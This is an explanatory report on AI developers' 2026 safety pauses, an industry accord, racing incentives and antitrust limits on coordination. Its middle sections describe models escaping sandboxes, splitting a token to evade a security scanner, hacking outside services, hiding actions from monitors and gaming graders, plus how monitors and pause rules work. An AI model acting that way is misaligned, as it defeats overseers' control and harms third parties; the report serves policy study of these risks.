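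This is a sensible response to the summer's break-ins. It covers training, so it applies to more of the development process than Huang's advice about products does, and Huang's company signed it. An outside auditor might also have asked why OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring system on the tests that went wrong.

But the accord is not a law, and it sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. The signatories said only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and private plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

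The companies promised to fix problems, but not to stop training, testing or using a model while they fix them. If an auditor reports in March that a sandbox leaks, the company can, without breaking its promise, keep running agents in it until it finishes the repair in June.

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

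These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, which had no system for monitoring whether companies kept them. They also mean the auditors will arrive up to a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. The public will probably be able to tell whether each company has hired an auditor by New Year's Eve. Learning what the auditors find will be harder, because under the accord they report to the company's board, and the companies haven't promised to publish the results.

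## What happened when developers paused in 2026?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta stopped or delayed some of their work in 2026. This was the first substantial test of whether AI companies will restrain themselves. In each case below, the company itself chose what to stop and when to start again.

| When in 2026 | Company that decided | What stopped | What continued | How long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
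| April | Anthropic | Changes to its production training environments | Testing and repair of those environments | About a month | Flaws were outpacing the checks |
| Before July | OpenAI | Internal deployment of a long-running model | Work on its safeguards | Not stated | The model got around its sandbox |
| July–August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Some research under new controls | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in |
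| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs and tests | Start date not stated | The break-in and early findings about Astra |
| August | OpenAI | Parts of Astra's development, and its release | Astra work that met stricter rules | Several weeks | Possible Critical cyber capability |
| August | Anthropic | Cyber tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Lower-risk training | Briefly for in-house tests, several weeks for most of the training | Break-ins during tests |
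| By September | Meta | Release of a Muse model | Unclear | Unclear | Safety and security concerns |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | AI agents' attacks on its own defences | 11 days | A model reached the internet |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on later versions | A newer version was out by late November | Unauthorised behaviour |
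| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Other research | At least six weeks | No particular incident |
| November | Anthropic | General release of some new models, and full internal deployment of one | Updates to existing models | Release hold still in place on 30 November | Safeguards needed more work |

### A model that wouldn't give up

OpenAI's first pause of the year was small. The company had built a model to work alone for very long periods. In about May, it had announced that the model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when a limited group inside the company used the model. In one test, it had to improve a public benchmark and post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions told entrants to post to GitHub,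 a public site for sharing code. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox, found one and posted its results on GitHub.

Another time, a security scanner blocked the model for carrying an authentication token, a kind of digital key. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them later.

OpenAI withdrew the model, turned these failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. It then reran some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught far more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every program the model had permission to kill on its machine if it hadn't timed out.

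This is roughly how a pause ought to work. A few people tried the model under supervision, OpenAI stopped when it misbehaved, and the only known result outside the company was that other entrants in the benchmark copied the model's method. But OpenAI didn't apply the lesson widely enough. It later explained that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployment and the largest training runs, and didn't cover every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July, the same day its staff linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

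### OpenAI's August pauses

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped frontier models on its research computers from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was separate and covered only the latest models meant for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that, besides Hugging Face, the agents had hacked four services that OpenAI didn't name.

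Astra had played no part in the break-in, but OpenAI slowed work on it on 7 August because it might have Critical cyber capabilities. By 18 August, some Astra training met the new security requirements and was running, while many other jobs were still waiting.

OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. As evidence, the company described a trap it had built from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. A model could work on the task or attack the security systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attacked those systems in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did.

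That large improvement suggests OpenAI used the time well, but OpenAI designed the trap, ran it and reported the result itself. The company had to stop again before the end of September.

### Eleven days in September

Around 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. This went further than the August pause because staff also could no longer use the company's best models in their own work.

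Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. OpenAI fixed what the agents had found, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

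OpenAI justified resuming by saying it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. An agent might therefore still find a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. This standard may be sensible, since no sandbox is perfect, but it relies heavily on the monitors.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety evaluator, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the repairs. The next day, OpenAI publicly announced that it had resumed training three weeks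 earlier.

During this pause, on 28 September, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. *AI #196*, thezvi's newsletter from late November, mentions that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by then, so customers waited at most about two months for a newer version.

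Less is known about Meta's delay. ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that Mark Zuckerberg cited the delay in September while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. In August, Meta had disclosed that a Muse model hacked another company during a badly configured test, but it is unclear whether that incident was related to the delay.

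### Anthropic's quieter pauses

In mid-August, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It had probably already stopped some of its training. On 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published by Anthropic, reported that after the break-ins the company disclosed in July, it had paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and paused higher-risk training environments (sets of tasks with a system for rewarding good results) for several weeks. Most of the training had resumed by then under a program that blocks attempts to escape, but some environments were still awaiting human review.

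The same post describes two earlier interventions. In February, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to tailor its answers to whatever was grading it. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier point.

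By spring, the company was producing new training environments faster than it could check them, so in April it stopped changing those it used in production. That month, it flagged more than 10 percent of them for faults, such as tasks that were broken or that a model could pass by cheating. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new product features for a while.

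A later Anthropic experiment suggests this work mattered. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside computers and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. None of the public models Anthropic tested misbehaved to the same degree. This is only one experiment, and Anthropic doesn't claim that cheating in training is the sole cause of misalignment. Still, repairing faulty environments looks like a better use of a pause than waiting.

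*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the post, says Anthropic's training pause "seems smaller in magnitude" than OpenAI's two-week pause. The comparison is uncertain because Anthropic didn't give exact dates or say how much of its training it had stopped.

Anthropic's November delay is different because no accident prompted it. Amodei said it was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company moved technical staff to safety and security and started setting up computing systems that would make its model weights harder to steal. It has also fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports.

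Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of AI development to estimate how much Anthropic's six weeks without pretraining would slow progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. The delay is so short presumably mainly because Anthropic's other research continues, so the pretraining run will start late but with better methods. He estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research would have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to it from now on. These figures depend on a speculative model of the future, but the comparison between the two measures is more believable than either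 number.

### Before the harm or after it?

The pauses mostly came after something had gone wrong. OpenAI paused training in the summer after its agents had broken into other companies, even though some of its staff had seen warning signs in May and June. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests after finding that its models had also broken into other companies, in one case months earlier. OpenAI paused again in September after another escape, but this time it acted quickly, and it says it contained the incident.

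Delays to releases have a better record. OpenAI held back Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer could use them. Anthropic's February rollback and November delay also came before any known harm. A release gives a company a natural point to ask whether a model is safe, whereas training continues unless someone interrupts it.

### Did the written promises do the work?

Astra comes closest to a case where a written threshold led to a stop. Once OpenAI decided on 7 August that the model might be Critical, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools and held back work that didn't meet its security rules.

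The other pauses look more like judgments made at the time. OpenAI's two-week stop followed an attack by models that it hadn't rated Critical, and the company said it needed an approach extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Anthropic's August post attributes its pauses to faults in its containment and training, not to a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Someone reading the policies in January could not have predicted most of these pauses. That doesn't make the decisions worse, because the faults might have stayed in place for longer if both companies had waited for a model to cross a written threshold.

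OpenAI has since adopted a much more specific rule. When its monitors raise a highest-priority alert, safety, security and research staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. In June, on-call staff let a suspicious test keep running. Under the new rule, doubt about such a test would be a reason to stop it, but only if the monitors had given the alert the highest priority.

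### Who checked?

Outsiders knew very little about the pauses while they were happening. OpenAI announced its two-week stop after it had ended, and the pause of the long-running model and the September pause also became public only after they were over. Anthropic made its August announcement after most of its training had resumed. Outsiders therefore could not have objected that a company was restarting too soon.

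Some outside evidence suggests that the delays were real. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra, although being told about a delay isn't the same as checking it. Anthropic disclosed its pretraining delay to investors in October, in the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog techtrenches.dev, accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But it points out that no outsider saw the original November date, and none will see the day pretraining starts.

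Both companies have promised to admit evaluators, who could eventually fill this gap. thezvi approves of the companies letting them in, but says evaluators have so far had less access than employees, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets.

### What did it cost?

Rivals don't seem to have slowed down in response. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI stopped training its best models. OpenAI released Astra 6.2 in the same month that Anthropic was delaying its next model. Both companies paused in August, but each was reacting to its own break-ins.

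The pauses clearly set the developers back. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing used by the work it monitors. Amodei says slower launches have led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He has also said that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up much of a lead of several months, so that hold would have set the company back far more than the six-week one. However, neither company reported losing revenue or users in its August post.

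Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the November delay. *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining a major set of indexes, which may also have raised the price. The rise therefore doesn't prove that investors like safety delays, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they would never tolerate one. Anthropic also kept selling new products, including updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

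### Two readings of the same year

Someone who trusts developers to stop could point out that no law forced any of these pauses, and that rivals kept working during them. OpenAI stopped using its best models internally for 11 days, found flaws and fixed them. It also halted the release of a model after its own researchers objected. Anthropic acted in November without waiting for an accident. These cases are strong evidence against the view that a company will never give up anything for safety.

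A sceptic could answer that the stops came late, covered only part of the work, and ended when the company chose. OpenAI needed a second pause within weeks of restarting its largest run, so its August judgment that the new safeguards were good enough was at least partly wrong. The September stop was the widest, but it ended before the public learned of the weaknesses METR and Redwood had found.

The sceptic has the stronger argument about Huang's advice to pause, fix the problem and continue. OpenAI followed that advice fairly closely in August and September, but the first fix didn't last. The year's events are less useful for judging whether a company would stop for much longer, because the broadest pause lasted 11 days and no company has yet faced a problem that it expected to take a year to fix.

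Amodei says that if Anthropic came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". thezvi doubts that he would recognise when that point had come. Anthropic faces a smaller decision in January, when it must either start pretraining or extend the delay. Amodei has promised to extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety, and Anthropic will judge for itself whether that progress is satisfactory.

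## Can one company stop while its rivals continue?

When developers paused in 2026, their rivals kept working. The pauses lasted only a few weeks, so the developers lost little. A developer that stopped training for a year might lose its customers, and a less careful company might build the dangerous system anyway. Companies cite these risks to explain why they haven't stopped, and sceptics cite them to argue that nobody should rely on companies to do so.

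### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to pause training until their safeguards catch up. The table gives one company's score for each outcome, and the other company faces the same table. The scores measure what the companies want, which may differ from what is good for everyone else.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 1 |
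| Company continues | 4 | 2 |

Continuing gives the company 4 points instead of 3 if its rival pauses, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival continues. Continuing is therefore always the better choice, so both companies continue and get 2 points each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because a company that believes its rival will pause can still gain a point by continuing.

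Now suppose any company that continues loses 2 points. Continuing then gives 2 points if the rival pauses and 0 if it doesn't, while pausing still gives 3 or 1, so pausing is better whatever the rival does. Any penalty above 1 point would have the same effect, whether it came from a regulator, a court or angry customers, as long as the companies expected it.

Even without a penalty, the game changes if an accident would also hurt the leader. Suppose continuing alone is worth only 2.5. A company will then pause if it expects its rival to pause, because 3 is more than 2.5, but it will still continue if it expects its rival to continue, because 2 is more than 1. With these numbers, mutual pausing is stable only if each company thinks the chance that its rival will pause is more than two in three. A penalty of half a point for continuing would lower that threshold to one in three.

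Huang thinks the market and existing liability already punish a company that continues unsafe work, so each company has enough reason to stop even if its rivals continue. That is plausible for an accident a company can pay for, but much less so for one that would bankrupt it.

Amodei seems to assume different versions at different times. His warning that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom" describes the first game, but his proposals for voluntary cooperation make more sense in the trust version. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) quotes an offer from the Anthropic Institute, part of Amodei's company, which said Anthropic expected to slow or temporarily pause development if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner." This offer also makes more sense in the trust version, because in the first game Anthropic would do best to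 break its promise as soon as its rivals had stopped.

Amodei also hopes to change the scores by making safety attractive, which he calls the "race to the top". In his November essay, he says that when new employees joined because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This may work well for a practice that requires little sacrifice, but if pausing would lose a company its lead, that is a lot to give up for better job applicants. thezvi objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence in order to lead by example, which encourages others to race too.

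Companies may also see their incentives differently. An executive who thinks a catastrophe would ruin everyone would pause if they trusted rivals to pause too, while one who sees no chance of catastrophe would use a rival's pause to get ahead. If the first executive knows what the second believes, neither will pause.

### More competitors, and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, extends the argument to any number of competitors. In its model, each team has a random level of skill and chooses how much safety to apply. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

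Suppose skill and safety both run from 0 to 1, and each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own, two teams will each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams will each choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. A team benefits from its own safety only if it wins, and it is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

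More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when every team knows the others' skill. The second-best team will then abandon all safety to try to catch up, and the leader can be only as safe as its lead in skill allows. With two teams, that lead averages one third, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent.

These figures depend heavily on how much the teams dislike losing. Suppose there were two teams, neither knew its own skill or its rival's, and each thought a rival's safe victory was half as good as its own. Both would then choose full safety, and there would be no disaster. The model also leaves out agreements and penalties. The information it covers is about the teams' skill, whereas outside evaluators could tell a company whether its rivals had really stopped. But if evaluators also revealed that a rival was close behind, they could make the race worse.

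### Half a trillion dollars of computing

In September 2026, Reuters saw a confidential draft of Anthropic's investor prospectus. According to its report, carried in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, the company expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade. About $414 billion of that, or 80 percent, was non-cancellable or payable even if Anthropic didn't use the computing. This consisted of obligations to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and equipment leases connected with Broadcom. Anthropic could mostly cancel its deal with xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, at 90 days' notice.

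The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), another account of the Reuters report, says Anthropic plans to spend the $518 billion in the coming year. That must be a mistake, because some of the contracts run until 2036. Anthropic's revenue for all of 2025 was just under $4.6 billion.

The total was blacked out in the public version of the prospectus, filed on 26 October, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. A later version put data centre commitments at $895.4 billion through 2045, according to a Fortune report relayed by UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. The later figure covers a longer period, so it doesn't show that the earlier one was wrong.

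An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that these contracts create "a powerful incentive against any pause". The contracts do put pressure on Anthropic to earn money, but it could pause training without leaving the machines idle. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving customers took at most 27 percent of the company's computing bill in the first half of 2026. Training, research and internal use took most of the rest. Anthropic says customers want more computing than it can supply, so it could stop training for a few months and sell them some of the computing that training would have used.

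A longer pause would be harder for Anthropic to afford, because customers would start leaving for better models. Nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025 came from two customers, and many of its largest clients aren't tied to long contracts. The pressure depends a lot on rivals, because customers would have fewer reasons to leave if rivals paused too.

The Common Dreams article also warns that once pension and index funds own the shares, millions of investors will have a reason to oppose a slowdown. Anthropic has since gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) on the conservative blog Hot Air. Its shares didn't fall when Amodei announced the six-week training delay, but a year-long pause would be a much harder test of investors' support. OpenAI has postponed its offering. *Apply time-tested wisdom to new challenges from AI*, in the Pahrump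 Valley Times, reports that Altman gave safety as the reason, although many investors also feared an AI bubble at the time.

### If China doesn't stop

If one American company pauses, the first to benefit will probably be another American company. Chinese competition is therefore a stronger argument against a long pause by all American developers than against a delay by one company. Amodei wants to slow down without letting China overtake, partly by restricting exports of advanced chips and protecting models from theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

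A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, models a race between a leader and a laggard. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes its four possible outcomes: both pause, both race, both want to pause but fear being cheated, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. In the newspaper's view, Amodei's essay assumes the last of these. In the model, greater fear of a catastrophe stops the laggard from sprinting, but taking away its chips does not. If that is right, showing Beijing evidence from incidents like the Hugging Face attack might do more good than another export control.

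President Trump said that "Whoever wins AI, wins." In the model, a bigger prize for the winner leaves less room for any agreement. China Daily, a state newspaper, complained that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global," according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

Governments willing to make an agreement would still have to check that the other side was complying. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training an AI model's successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Common Dreams is more optimistic about verification, because the most advanced chips come from a few factories and frontier training needs enormous data centres. Inspectors could probably count chips but would find it much harder to tell how they were being used, so an agreement that limited chips might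 be easier to check than one that limited the speed of AI progress.

### Does competition force anyone?

Huang rejects the claim that companies have no choice. "These are companies with agency," he told Ezra Klein, according to Tom's Hardware. He added that he couldn't accept that Americans were pushing developers to release untested products.

Huang is right that nobody forces a company to release a model. The companies in the game also choose freely, and a rich company can survive the lower score it gets for pausing alone. If a developer's model hurts somebody, "our rivals would have done it" is a poor defence. But his reply doesn't show that stopping alone would make other people safer. Anthropic has said that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a better way to decide what happens next.

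That could be true, but it is also convenient for developers that want to continue. As Felstead points out, each developer may believe it is more careful than the others and conclude that it should keep going. At most one of them can be right about being the most careful.

### Three attempts to slow down together

In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Amodei now says a slowdown made little sense then because nobody could have used the time well. He compares studying the alignment of those early models to trying to understand human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn much more from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

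The second attempt came in July 2026, when senior employees at several leading developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It refers to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The signatories asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. They were describing the first game, which their own companies were playing, but they signed as employees and couldn't commit those companies to anything.

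Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposes three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with other governments. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains what the second step might involve. For example, if a model could break into software at a certain success rate, its developer would have to pass agreed alignment checks before taking it further. Companies could also limit training compute or the use of AI to improve AI.

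Altman, Musk and Hassabis all responded favourably that day. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Neither Musk nor Altman endorsed the full plan.

Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) distinguishes the first of the three steps, letting in evaluators, from the other two. The first step costs Anthropic money and reduces its confidentiality, so the promise is credible. The other two would also restrain its competitors. Altman matched only the first step, which helps outsiders see what a company is doing but doesn't slow it down.

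OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said a few days later that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The talks seemed to be about cooperating on safety rather than slowing development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

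Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But they automatically treat some kinds as illegal, including agreements between rivals to fix prices or limit what they produce. Felstead thinks a court could treat a joint pause this way, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

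Companies that agreed to stop unsafe work together might break antitrust law even if their aim was safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price. The association argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A judge might treat AI differently if the danger were catastrophic, but a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to get a ruling.

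The legal risk of a joint pause depends on how companies arrange it. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer pause work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers then pause work on similar models. There is little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause. A formal contract between the companies carries the most risk. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with a shared auditor, who can trigger the pauses. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause hold, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, also help prove that rivals made an agreement. Companies therefore take on more legal risk if they try to guarantee that they will all pause.

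Companies have little official guidance on collaborating with competitors. The Biden administration withdrew the government's guidelines in December 2024. The agencies hadn't replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*. Holland & Knight says existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection. A court would look much more favorably on a promise to fund safety research together, with each company setting its own timetable, than on a promise to slow down.

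Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let rivals coordinate on safety. Lehane says OpenAI doesn't need one for its current talks. They could both be right, since discussing how to secure a sandbox carries much less legal risk than agreeing to delay training. Some lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies worry that a waiver would strengthen the biggest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

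Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrower exemption that would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Bloomberg reported that it had become part of an annual defence bill. The exemption could help one developer warn another about a flaw that let its agents escape. As Bloomberg describes it, the exemption covers sharing information but not an agreement to stop.

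On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying customers across the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make customers' subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026).

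The lawsuit relies heavily on public statements, including the employees' letter. Executives can praise an essay without promising to follow it, and the companies' new releases that autumn make a secret slowdown harder to believe. But the case already shows that Felstead's worry was realistic, because four executives publicly agreed that safety needed more time, and within a week their statements had given lawyers material for a complaint.

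### Is it just a cartel?

Khan, who used to enforce these laws, opposes an exemption because it would let AI companies police themselves. She compares the plan to Meta's self-governance efforts from about 2018, which she says seemed designed to keep the government away. Juries later found that Meta had concealed evidence of harm to children and teenagers.

*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, also raises Perault's concern that compliance costs favour established companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down.

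In a post on X, archived by The Code, Amodei answered the charge of favouring big companies. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading developers and leave smaller ones with an advantage, and pointed to the exemptions in California's SB 53. This is a fair answer about competition from start-ups, because slowing only the most advanced models would help other developers catch up, which a cartel would not normally want.

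The answer is less convincing about customers. Research is one of a developer's biggest costs. If all the leading companies agreed to do less of it, each could save money while its customers had no better alternative. Even companies that sincerely wanted safety would have a financial reason to make the slowdown longer or broader than safety required, so somebody outside the industry should decide what the companies may agree on and when the agreement ends.

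### Scientists, chemical companies and nuclear plants

Rivals have restrained themselves before, with mixed results. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked scientists around the world to hold off on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the research it funded.

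The moratorium lasted only about seven months, and the people who observed it were mostly academics, who competed for discoveries but had no shareholders or customers to lose. Even so, the later rules came under pressure when a valuable prize was in sight. In 1977, Science reported that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, had used a DNA carrier before the institutes certified it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* draws a contrast with AI, saying that scientific rivals may be able to hold back but "commercial rivals rarely" do.

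The chemical industry is a better test of how commercial rivals behave. In 1984, a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Four years later, the main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that required its members to follow codes on pollution and safety. At first the programme had no independent checks or serious penalties. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical companies and found that the members were improving their environmental performance more slowly.

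Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated that taking part raised a plant's air pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 percent compared with similar plants, but cut accidents by about two-thirds. This may be because an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while the neighbours breathe most of the pollution. If so, companies regulate themselves better when they suffer much of the harm, as in the version of the game where continuing alone is worth only 2.5. The attack on Hugging Face was more like pollution, because the worst damage was to somebody else's servers.

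Nuclear power has the most encouraging record. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspectors, some borrowed from other plants, grade each plant, and chief executives hear the grades in front of their peers. The industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one a year by the late 1990s, though the institute wasn't solely responsible, because the government also tightened its rules after the accident.

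Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because another bad accident at any plant could have closed them all. AI developers may be in a similar position. Amodei says every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. But most of the utilities had local monopolies, so an operator could show a visiting engineer its mistakes without losing customers. AI developers compete for customers and guard the methods an inspector would most need to see.

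The institute also had the backing of a regulator. For years the institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, and the plant's owner did little. In March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down. The institute then sent the owner a damning assessment, and the company's top executives left.

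## What could binding government rules add, and what could go wrong with them?

No American AI law gives an agency the kind of power the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used to shut down the Peach Bottom plant, which it considered unsafe. People who want such a law often start with who bears the risk, since most of the people exposed to it never agreed to take it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares AI development to Russian roulette. He told the Associated Press that the companies themselves say there is a good chance human life will end if they build superintelligence, AI that exceeds human intelligence.

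Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. That number is a guess, and a future could go very badly without killing everyone. But an executive who believes the risk is anywhere near that high has a weak case for taking it on everyone else's behalf.

The three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, disagree about how real the danger is. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, contrasts Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who are sure that governments should act immediately, with Yann LeCun, who is sure that such fears are ridiculous. Hadfield thinks governments can't settle the argument, because the people most likely to know the answers work for AI companies and must keep what they know secret. She would start with a compulsory register, in which developers would tell the government,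 in confidence, how they had trained and tested their most advanced models and what risks they knew of. Hers is a good argument for some law even if LeCun turns out to be right.

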